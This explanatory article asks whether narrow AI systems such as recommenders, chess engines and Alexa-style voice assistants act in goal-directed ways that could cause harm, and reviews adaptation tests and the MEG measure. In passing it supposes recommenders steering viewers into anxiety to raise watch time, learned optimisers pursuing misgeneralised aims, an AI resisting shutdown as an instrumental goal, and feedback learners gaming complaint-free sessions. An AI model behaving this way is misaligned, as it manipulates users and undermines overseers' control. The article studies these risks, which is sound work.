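# Do narrow AI systems show goal-directed behaviour that could be harmful?

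## What "narrow", "goal-directed" and "harmful" mean

Narrow artificial intelligence is software that does one kind of task. A chess engine picks chess moves, a video recommender ranks videos for users, and a voice-controlled timer turns a spoken request into a countdown. General-purpose systems, most of which now rest on large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text), do many kinds of task, and much of the debate about AI with harmful goals concerns them. But the question also arises for narrow systems, partly because so many people use them and partly because engineers say that a recommender "maximises" watch time or that a chess engine "tries" to win. Whether such words are literally true depends on what a goal is.

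Whether an AI system is narrow or general-purpose depends on the variety of tasks it can do, not on how well it does them. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert review, describes narrow AI as specialised in one specific task or a few very similar ones. It counts a system that does many different tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, as general-purpose. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superhuman general AI, lists the protein-structure program AlphaFold as narrow, along with chess programs and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, but it was narrow because it could only play Go. Narrow systems are also not necessarily safe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) leaves narrow AI outside its scope but notes that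 such systems can be highly relevant to risk.

### How a system comes to choose its outputs

Engineers usually train a system to turn a sound or a viewing history into an output, rather than writing the rule by hand. They choose an *objective*, a quantity such as the number of wrong answers or the minutes people watch, and run a training procedure that adjusts numbers inside the system to improve the objective. The result is a *policy*, a rule that gives an output or action for each situation. In a small problem, the policy can be a lookup table with one entry per situation. Larger problems need a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that also gives outputs for inputs that did not appear in training.

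In *supervised learning*, people supply the right answers. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the example of a spam filter. Humans label emails as spam or not spam, the system learns which features go with which label, and it then sorts new mail. The part of a voice timer that turns sound into words can learn in the same way, from recordings paired with transcripts. Training scores each answer separately and gives no credit for its later effects in the world.

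In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns from a number called the *reward*, which it receives after it acts, rather than from correct answers. In a recommender, the *state* might be the viewer's recent history, the *action* the next video to show, and the reward the minutes the viewer then watches. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over time. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0, only the immediate reward matters, and the system is *myopic*. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, sets γ at 1 for chess, where the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. An opening move therefore has value only through the result it leads to.

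*Q-learning* is a common way of finding such a policy. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it moves the estimate a little towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, s′ the new state, max Q(s′, a′) the value of the best action available there, and α the learning rate. An invented example shows why the discount factor, γ, matters so much for recommenders. Suppose the current estimate for showing a clip is 10 minutes. The viewer watches for only 4, but ends up in a state where the best next video has an estimated value of 20. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the target is 4 + 18 = 22, and the estimate rises to 11.2. With γ at 0, the target is 4, and the estimate falls to 9.4. The estimate rises in the first case because the target includes the value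 of the state in which the clip left the viewer.

Q-learning is *model-free*. It stores how well actions have turned out but not why, and it has to act at random now and then to find out about actions it hasn't tried. *Model-based* methods have a description of how actions change the state, which they can use to look ahead. Chess engines don't have to learn theirs, because the rules of chess specify exactly which position follows from each move.

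Training and use are different phases, though people often talk as if they were one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a system's outputs no longer depend on the training objective once training has ended. A finished recommender applies numbers that did well on watch time during training, but it does not check watch time and try to raise it. Some systems do keep learning after release. *What is AI?*, the OECD's commentary on the definition of AI agreed by its member countries, gives the examples of personalised music recommenders and speech recognisers that adapt to one person's voice. It also warns that later adaptation may undo safety assurances that held at release.

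### Three things that people call a goal

Someone who says a recommender has a goal may mean its *purpose*, which is whatever its makers wanted it for. They may also mean its *training objective*, the quantity that training increased. A stricter meaning is an *internal aim*, which requires the running system to contain a representation of some outcome and use it to select among possible outputs.

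Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them against an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either. Training has shaped them to make few errors, but they don't do any searching themselves.

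European law also separates a system's purpose from its objective. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant may be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help a certain department with its work. Under the Commission's guidelines, an objective is explicit when a developer has encoded it, for instance as a cumulative reward, and implicit when an observer can only deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. Although the guidelines call objectives "internal to the system", a spam filter has an objective in this sense without representing any outcome.

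On a video site, the makers' purpose, the training objective and the system's own aim can all differ. Suppose the makers want viewers to find things they enjoy and to come back, since the site lives on advertising. Enjoyment is hard to measure, so the engineers train the recommender on minutes watched. If a viewer falls asleep with the player running for forty minutes, those minutes count towards the training objective but don't serve the makers' purpose. Suppose also that the trained network contains a small search, which predicts where each video will lead the viewer and picks the one that leads to a particular outcome. That outcome need not be minutes watched. If nearly all the long sessions in the training data passed through live football, training might have produced the aim of getting people to live football, which would have scored just as well while the pattern held. In the summer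 break, the system would still competently steer people towards football channels, even though they had no live matches to show.

The football case is invented, and is based on a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues in which a system learns to reach the doors in a maze where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the system might head for the doors or for anything red, and we cannot tell which from its behaviour in training. They add that the conditions under which training produces an internal search are very poorly understood. A recommender may well have a purpose and a training objective but no internal aim.

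### From thermostat to planner

Systems that appear to pursue goals can be placed on a rough scale according to how they do it. A thermostat is near the bottom. It measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account, in which a goal-directed system reaches the same end state from different starting points and corrects for disturbances, as the human body does in keeping the water content of the blood at 90%. The problem with this account is that it also covers a marble in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. Unlike the marble, a thermostat has an inner state that represents its target, the setting on the dial, but it doesn't predict what its switching will do.

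Habits rank higher, but they don't meet the standard for goal-directed action set by the psychologist Dickinson, whose work Okasha discusses. Dickinson asked what happens when a rat has learned to press a lever for a reward and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing is a habit. Dickinson required a goal-directed action to respond both to the current value of the outcome and to whether the action still produces it. (Okasha thinks the second requirement is too strict for animals.) A system trained by Q-learning and then frozen is like the habitual rat. Its stored values may reflect consequences many steps away, but if the reward changes, its choices stay the same until someone trains it again.

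Systems at the top predict the outcomes of their options and choose by comparing them. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* contrasts two players of noughts and crosses. One works out its move from the rules by searching ahead, and the other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching player still plays perfectly, but the table now loses to almost anybody. Formal tests of goal-directedness rely on changes of this kind, because ordinary performance can make a system look more or less goal-directed than it is. The Portia spider, for example, makes long detours to reach its prey and seems to survey the route beforehand, but in experiments that Okasha reports, it followed a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision.

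The voice timer is barely on the scale, because its speech recogniser maps sounds to words and does not act to correct anything. A recommender is usually near habit, though its makers could add prediction and search. A chess engine is at the planner's end, but it predicts only positions on a board, so the outcomes it compares do not include the power switch or the opponent's state of mind.

A system that plans can have *instrumental goals*, outcomes it pursues because they help it reach another goal. In chess, winning the queen is an instrumental goal on the way to checkmate. Writers on AI risk worry about instrumental goals that would serve almost any end, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it is switched off. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* treats the pursuit of power as a consequence of long-term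 goals, not as part of the definition of goal-directed behaviour. A system that plays a board game can therefore be goal-directed and have no use for power outside the game.

### Error, side effect and means

A narrow system can cause harm in different ways, which call for different remedies. The simplest is *error*, where the system does badly on its own training objective and better training would help. For example, the timer registers "fifteen minutes" as "fifty" and the dinner burns, or the spam filter throws out an email from a hospital.

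Harm as a *side effect* happens when the system does its task well. For example, a recommender trained on minutes watched shows a student an excellent series at midnight, and the student sleeps through an exam. The lost sleep doesn't add to the minutes watched, so the recommender would make the same choices if the student could watch as much and still be rested. Making the recommender more accurate would not prevent this harm and could make it worse.

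Harm is a *means* when the system reaches its objective through it. Suppose that anxious viewers watch more, and that a recommender shows alarming videos because they make people anxious. The anxiety is then an instrumental goal, or at least functions as one. If anxiety no longer led to more viewing, and the system had time to adjust, it should stop favouring alarming videos. In the side-effect case, the system would recommend the same videos even if lost sleep had no effect on anything else. Criminal law has a similar distinction between a result that someone acts to bring about and one that the person merely foresees.

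An observer who sees only the harm cannot tell these apart. A viewer might be distressed because the system misclassified a video, because the video was gripping, or because the system's policy has come to depend on distress. Simple systems can also do damage, and the OECD stresses that a system is not free of risk just because it is simple.

### Does a recommender have goals?

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, argue that YouTube's recommendation algorithm and its users together form a goal-driven agent. They call a system an agent if it can choose among actions and something in its environment depends on the choice. An agent is goal-driven if it chooses its own actions and those actions can be modelled as choices based on expected results, with outcomes better on average than random. In YouTube's case, the users supply the steady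 stream of clicks and viewing times from which the whole system learns, and they need not share its goal or know that it has one. The article compares this with an online game in which paired strangers guess each other's label for a picture. Each player wants points, while the system as a whole produces accurately labelled images.

Others think that results alone don't show whether a system has goals. For Hubinger and colleagues, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal algorithm and cannot be determined from its behaviour. Okasha comes to a similar view from biology. He argues that behaviour fits too many possible goals, and that the best hope of a real common feature is an inner representation of the end state that helps to produce the behaviour. Without one, he suspects, people just project goals onto whatever looks purposeful. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Okasha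 also discusses, doubts that there is a sharp line between real and apparent goals, and asks only whether it is useful to describe a system as if it had goals.

The broad definition causes a problem when the subject is harm, because it doesn't distinguish side effects from means. Cristianini and colleagues adopt the cybernetician Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does". If a recommender keeps people up at night more than a random one would, the slogan implies that lost sleep is one of its purposes. Their definition also covers systems that merely hold something steady, such as thermostats. The strict definition excludes too much, because even if trial and error over millions of viewers had shaped a policy to exploit their anxiety, this would not count as a goal unless some part of the network represented anxiety as a target.

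A workable middle course is to call behaviour goal-directed when the system chooses it because of its effect on some outcome, so that the behaviour would change if the effect did. This definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally, and it separates lost sleep from anxiety in the examples above. However, it leaves open how much time the system has to change. A recommender that isn't retrained will repeat its choices whatever happens to its viewers. If it is retrained nightly on fresh data, it may drop those choices within a week, but in that case the system that adapts is the whole arrangement of software, users and retraining that Cristianini and colleagues had in mind.

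## How goal-directedness is tested and measured

Researchers can't learn from watching a system do its ordinary work how it would behave if its actions had different effects, so they have devised tests. The main ones start from Dennett's idea about when it makes sense to speak of goals.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Dennett used a chess computer to explain what he called the *intentional stance*. An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, which is hopeless in practice, or from its program, which is possible but slow. It is much quicker to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine wants to win, knows the rules and will find a good move. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett counted anything as an intentional system if the stance predicts its behaviour successfully and more efficiently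 than the alternatives. By this definition, good chess computers qualify whether or not they "really" have desires.

Successful prediction is an easy test to pass, however, because some goal fits any behaviour. Rohin Shah made this objection well known among AI safety researchers. Theorists usually represent a goal as a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others. For instance, a voice timer that crashes every Tuesday perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 for crashing every Tuesday and 0 for anything else. So being able to describe a system as maximising something is no evidence that it has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply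 goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that Shah misses a connection between consistent preferences and goals.

One solution is to require the goal to be simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Get to the cheese" is a short description of thousands of routes through a maze, while the Tuesday function only repeats what the timer did. Orseau and colleagues built a formal definition on this idea in 2018. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies two faults with it. First, the definition can't detect a goal in a system that makes a single choice between two options, because no goal is simpler to describe than the choice itself. Second, it considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake a lucky accident for a goal. The paper's example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a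 pipe, which the definition could treat as having the goal of keeping the water back.

### The adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, propose testing whether a system is an agent by changing the consequences of its actions. They count it as an agent if it would then switch to another policy. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit qualifies, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe stays the same size if the pipe gets wider, so it does not qualify.

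Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares in a row. It steps left or right, but the ground is icy. With probability p = 0.75 it lands on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. A step to the right gets the cheese if the mouse lands on the right and the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or if it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). The total probability is 0.70, compared with 0.30 for a step to the left. Now suppose an experimenter changes one of the two probabilities.

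| Mouse lands where it steps (p) | Cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese, stepping right | Chance of cheese, stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Suppose the cheese is on the right, and the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite to its step. A mouse that is after the cheese should then step left in order to slide right, while a mouse that only has a habit of stepping right would still step right. In the original set-up, both mice would step right, so nobody could have told them apart.

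The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese for a single trial, the mouse will go the wrong way, but that error is not evidence about its goals. The experimenter therefore has to keep the new probabilities for many trials and observe the mouse once its behaviour has stabilised.

A change in behaviour isn't enough to show goal-directedness either, because some things respond to their surroundings without aiming at a result, as a puddle does when it freezes. To rule this out, Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the action and its consequences, for example by making the mouse land on a random square whichever way it steps. If the mouse was adapting in order to get the cheese, it should stop responding to where the cheese is, because its choice of step no longer makes a difference.

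Breaking a later link in the causal chain separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is standing. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. In the earlier hypothetical example of anxious viewers, the equivalent test would be to break the link between anxiety and watch time, retrain the recommender and see whether it still favours alarming videos.

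The results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this, and hold that whether something counts as a decision depends on the variables chosen.

### The thermostat and its designers

Where one draws the boundary of the system matters even more. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold, making the room colder. The thermostat alone therefore fails the adaptation test. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would probably have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes.

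Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that in reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent but the finished, frozen policy generally does not. Most trained policies would adapt to an altered environment only if someone retrained them in it. They consider this an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

The thermostat passes the test only because its designers are people, who would have passed without it. Training is different because the adaptation can happen there without any engineer having had the idea. For example, if alarming videos hold viewers, a training process can adjust the policy by trial and error to show more of them.

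If auditors test only the frozen policy of a commercial recommender, they will probably find that it doesn't adapt. The company can truthfully report this even if training selected the recommender's choices for their effects on viewers. The finding still helps auditors predict what will happen when someone intervenes. If the company filters out alarming videos, a frozen policy will not develop another way to make people anxious, but a recommender that the company retrains every night might.

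The word "generally" allows for exceptions. The noughts-and-crosses player that searches can switch to the reversed rules without retraining, provided it is informed of the change. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can simply tell a human that an action's consequences have changed. With a program, someone may have to edit the rules it uses for looking ahead, and it is a matter of judgement whether this informs the system or turns it into a different one.

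Drawing an agent's boundary too narrowly can also hide a goal. In *actor-critic* training, a form of reinforcement learning, one component (the critic) learns to estimate accurately how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) learns to pick the action with the highest estimate. If a modeller treats only the critic as an agent, the analysis suggests that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward. Kenton and colleagues call this conclusion incorrect, because a coarser model that treats the pair as one agent shows it trying to influence both. They also use the adaptation test to question a recommender design that earlier researchers had judged safe.

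### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The adaptation test gives only a yes or no answer. It also requires the modeller to label some quantities, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. The mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them. For these reasons, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) returned to Dennett's idea of prediction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* and quantified it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

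MEG(π) = max over m of E [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, s is what it observes, d is the option it picks and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that come up when the system follows π. m is a model of a system with the goal being tested, and m(d | s) is the probability it gives to option d. The logarithm scores each prediction. The score is 0 if the model gave the actual choice a probability of 1, and it falls further below 0 the smaller that probability was. Giving every option the same probability scores log (1/n).

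If the model assumed perfect play, only flawless systems would seem to have goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore use a whole family of models, one for each level of success, and keep the one that predicts best. Each member of the family is the most random policy that achieves its level of success ("entropy" is a measure of randomness), so it assumes as little as possible about the system apart from the goal and how well the system does. For a single decision, the models have this form:

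m(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

U(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in situation s, and the sum covers all the options. The parameter β measures competence. At β = 0 the model chooses at random, as β grows it picks the best option more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst.

In their worked example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The model gives the move towards the cheese a probability of exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)), which is 0.8 when β is log 2 (using natural logarithms throughout). The model's average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best model predicts every move with certainty, and the MEG is 0 − (−0.69)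 = 0.69. A mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0.

A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, but with β at −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be given a minus sign. Without one, a high MEG for viewers' anxiety would show that a recommender's choices depend strongly on anxiety, but someone would still have to check whether those choices raise or lower it. Scores for different systems are also hard to compare because the maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, so a system that makes thousands of choices from long menus can score far higher than a mouse choosing between two squares.

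MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure, MEG, on a grid of four rows and ten columns, in which a simulated agent has to reach a goal square without being blown over a cliff. The agent's MEG for the reward was 2.4 when they made it act at random 10% of the time, 0.20 at 50%, and 0.008 at 90%.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that a system can't be goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. If none of the system's choices affect the utility, all policies do equally well. The most random of these is to choose uniformly at random, so that is the only model in the family, and the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is 0. A program that forecasts rain cannot be goal-directed towards rain, however accurate its forecasts are. It could in principle be goal-directed towards umbrella sales, if people buy umbrellas because of its forecasts.

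Shah's objection applies again if goal-directedness is measured with respect to a system's own actions. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation then gets the maximum score, because some utility function favours exactly those actions. Leaving the system's outputs out of the goal avoids this. For a recommender, the goal would be defined over what viewers do or want afterwards, not over the list of videos. The goal needn't be known in advance, because one version of the method searches many possible utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using this version when someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but doesn't know in what way.

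Another of their theorems shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of affairs tomorrow, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. Researchers can therefore look for signs of a long-term goal without waiting for the outcome. However, unlike the cuts in the adaptation test, MEG cannot distinguish an intermediate goal from a final one.

MEG has severe practical limits. Researchers must be able to run different policies in the system's environment to compute it, so an outsider with only a video site's logs could not do so. The calculation may also be unmanageable for large systems. The score holds only for the situations used to calculate it. For example, a maze-running agent that has learned to head for red things would get a high MEG for reaching doors as long as all the doors were red.

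MEG also depends on skill, since a clumsy mouse scores lower than a nimble one even if both want the cheese equally. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to remove this effect by dividing how much a system beats random choice by how much it would beat random choice if it used its abilities fully. One task was to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks. Most of the language models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. The method relies on splitting a task into parts and testing each separately, which is probably harder with a system that does only one thing.

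### A fact about the system, or about the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system, and they support this with several difficult cases.

One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They infer that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards whatever it cannot influence. This is wrong for MEG, which gives every policy in such a case a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the 0 in a footnote, but reply that it is also the highest score available there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. Their reply treats MEG as a share of the maximum, but MEG measures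 evidence compared with blind guessing, so 0 means that there is no evidence. In another of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. The score is again 0 if the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up.

They make a stronger case when they ask how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to keep it from other mice. An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows this problem clearly, although they present the result as sensible. On the grid with the cliff, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when their algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the policy's moves, the score stayed between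 32 and 36. The algorithm had found a narrower goal than the true one, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and "reach those squares" predicted its moves better than "reach any of the four".

More observation of the same kind would not correct this, but an intervention could. If someone made the nearest squares worthless and recalculated the policy, the new policy would head for the other squares. MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their measure with changes to the environment to separate true goals from spurious ones. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, also proposes interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

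Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate a different difficulty with the example of two mice competing for one piece of cheese. What each mouse should do depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Pricing programs that react to each other's prices face a similar problem. This limits what anyone can compute, but it doesn't show that there is no goal-directedness to measure, and Rajcic and Søgaard agree that a lack of measurement isn't evidence that it is absent.

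They also looked for goals inside networks by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then training another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, since the same task can take many internal forms. But sorting points into groups involves no action with later effects, so these networks had a training objective but no goal under this definition. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that do act.

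A goal-directedness score depends on the model, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. The speed of a train also depends on the reference point, and two people who choose the same one will get the same answer. Dennett gave a similar reply to the phrase "in the eye of the beholder". In a passage that appears in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict the whole human future from physics without thinking of people as having beliefs. He says they would be missing "something perfectly objective", which is the patterns in human behaviour that one can describe only from the intentional stance.

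Rajcic and Søgaard don't think the measures are fundamentally misguided. They mainly ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the methods only where suitable. This seems right, because calling a recommender goal-directed is incomplete without specifying the outcome it is directed towards, whether "recommender" includes its retraining, and the conditions under which it was tested.

### Questions to ask of each system

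Nobody outside the companies can run the full tests on most commercial software, but outsiders can often use its design and behaviour to answer simpler questions, at least partly. One is whether the system predicts outcomes, like the noughts and crosses player that searches, or has only stored what worked in training.

To tell whether a system adapts, and which part of it does, evaluators need to know whether the policy is frozen, how often the company retrains it, and whether the new training data include the results of the system's earlier outputs.

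Which effects training rewards depends on the time horizon. If a recommender is myopic and its reward is the next click, training does not directly reward choices for their effect on a viewer next month. Training on total viewing over a year does, provided that it can attribute a gain in December to a choice in January.

Finally, a test should consider what the system can affect. A speech recogniser can change what a timer does, a chess engine can change a position on a board, and a recommender can change what millions of people see and perhaps what they want. A system cannot be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot influence, so the extent of its influence also limits which harms it could be aiming at.

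## Voice assistants: from spoken command to response

People have accused voice assistants of things such as laughing at their owners, eavesdropping and telling a child to touch a live plug. For most of their history, Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri were chains of separate parts, each doing one small job. Their makers are now replacing this design with large language models, but the best-known incidents involved the older design.

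### One request, step by step

Suppose someone in a kitchen says, "Alexa, set a timer for ten minutes." A small neural network in the speaker, the *wake-word detector*, has been repeatedly checking the latest sound for the word "Alexa". Engineers train it on recordings with and without the word, which lowers its error rate. They also set a threshold for how probable "Alexa" must be before the speaker reacts. A high threshold means the owner has to repeat herself, but a low one means the speaker often reacts to the television.

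After the detector reacts, the smart speaker usually sends the audio that follows to the company's servers, where a *speech recogniser* turns it into text. Training raises the probability that the recogniser assigns to the human-typed transcript of each recording. Engineers then measure how many words it gets wrong on recordings not used in training.

The next part works out what the text is asking for. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how Alexa does this with three kinds of label. "Play a song by Taylor Swift" belongs to the music *domain*, its *intent* is to play a song, and "Taylor Swift" fills the *slot* for the artist. For the timer, the intent might be SetTimer, and "ten minutes" fills the slot for the duration. The usual training penalty for such a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave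 to the right label. The penalty is 0.05 if it gave SetTimer 95%, and 3.0 if it gave only 5%. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the average penalty over a large set of labelled requests.

If the speaker had left out the duration, a *dialogue manager* would have prompted them for it. The complete request goes to the timer, which is ordinary code that counts down and involves no learning. A speech synthesiser, trained to sound like recordings of a human voice, then generates a spoken confirmation that the timer has started.

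The word "intent" causes confusion here because it refers to a type of user request, not to intent in the legal or moral sense. An "intent classifier" sorts what users want, and an assistant with hundreds of intents has hundreds of things people can ask it for. Alexa's StopIntent, for example, is the label for a customer saying "stop".

No part of this chain passes the adaptation test for outcomes in the kitchen, because no part uses information about them. Suppose that ten-minute timers began to ruin people's dinners. The finished classifier would still label a request for one SetTimer, and so would a retrained classifier, because the people who label the training examples would still choose that label.

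### Learning from rephrasings and interruptions

Labelling requests by hand is slow and expensive, so Amazon looked for ways to learn from what customers do when a request goes wrong. This approach does take the consequences of Alexa's behaviour into account. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that had by then been running in Alexa for more than nine months. In its main example, a customer asks for the band Imagine Dragons, and the speech recogniser transcribes this as "play maj and dragons". Alexa replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, but others repeat the request more clearly, and their second attempts show what the first group probably wanted.

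The method starts from three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers. It cuts them into sessions, in which no more than 45 seconds pass between one request and the next, and marks each session as a success or a failure. A session fails if the customer interrupts with something like "stop", or gives up after Alexa couldn't handle the request. Every other session counts as a success. The program then treats the logs as a network of paths from one request to the next, and scores each possible replacement t for a request s:

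score(t) = P(success | t) × Σ P(t reached from s in n steps)

The sum runs over the number of steps, n. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of customers whose request the assistant hears as "maj and dragons" next say "play imagine dragons", that the rest give up, and that "play imagine dragons" leads directly to success 90% of the time. Replacing the misheard words with "play imagine dragons" scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Leaving them unchanged scores 0 because nobody was satisfied with the result.

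Every day, the program puts its best replacements into a lookup table. When a new request matches an entry, Alexa swaps in the replacement before interpreting the request, without asking the customer first. In a comparison lasting over two weeks, this cut the rate of failed requests by more than 30%. Three months after the launch, replacements that did significantly better than the original wording outnumbered those that did worse by 11.8 to 1.

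The table fails the adaptation test on its own, as any fixed table would, but passes when combined with the daily update. The update compares how often customers run into trouble with and without a rewrite, and blocks rewrites that do worse. If customers began to object when "play babe shark" got them "Baby Shark", the update would block that rewrite because of its effect. This is goal-directed behaviour in the sense used here, though the goal is only a session that ends without a complaint. The score doesn't include anything that happens after the session, such as a change in what the customer asks for next month.

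Even this modest objective differs from what the customer wants. Ponnusamy and colleagues give two examples of bad rewrites, one of which changed a request for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" to "Carter Four". They suggest that the original request had often failed for a while, so people settled for something similar and the program learned the substitution. A request counts as successful if nothing visibly goes wrong, so a listener who gets the wrong album and leaves without complaining can count as satisfied. This program could only replace one request with another that customers had already made, but a more capable learner with more options might find worse ways to keep people from complaining.

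The system also changed the data from which it learned. Once Alexa turns "babe shark" into "baby shark", customers stop correcting the error, and later logs mostly record how people react to the rewrite. If a real song called "Babe Shark" then came out, the old data would be misleading and the new data would be hard to interpret. A later Amazon paper, *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022), reports that ignoring this effect led over time to both wrong and missed rewrites. Its new method, which accounts for how each rewrite has performed, reduced defects by up to 31.22% and adapted faster when preferences changed across many customers. "Self-aware" here means only that the statistics allow for the system's own past rewrites. The older system's problem came from ignoring its influence on customers, which is nearly the opposite of exploiting it.

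Park and colleagues used the same kind of feedback to retrain the part of the assistant that interprets requests. One model picks out failures that look systematic, and another finds a better interpretation for them. The second relies on the assumption that if a customer rephrases a failed request and the new version works, the interpretation of the new version was also right for the old one. In 2,000 test cases, the retrained system did better than the old one in 367 and worse in 196, and most of the rest were ties. The gain was clear for general-knowledge questions (77 better, 25 worse) but not for controlling devices (8 better, 4 worse). Again, the process responds to whether customers are satisfied within a session. It turns their reactions into new labels and trains the classifier on them in the ordinary way.

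### Suggestions that nobody asked for

Alexa sometimes offers things unprompted. In 2020, Amazon's engineers described a feature that guesses what a customer might want next. When someone asks how long to steep tea, Alexa answers five minutes and then offers to set a timer. One early prototype responded to a request for chicken recipes by offering to play chicken sounds. The feature used *bandit* learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that tries options, records the immediate response and drops those that do badly.

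If people who asked about tea stopped accepting the offer of a timer, the assistant would stop offering one. The feature and its learning process therefore pass the adaptation test, and they are directed towards getting offers accepted. Whether that could do harm depends mostly on what the company counts as a good response. An assistant that learned from purchases would favour offers that lead to sales, including sales to people who can't afford what they buy.

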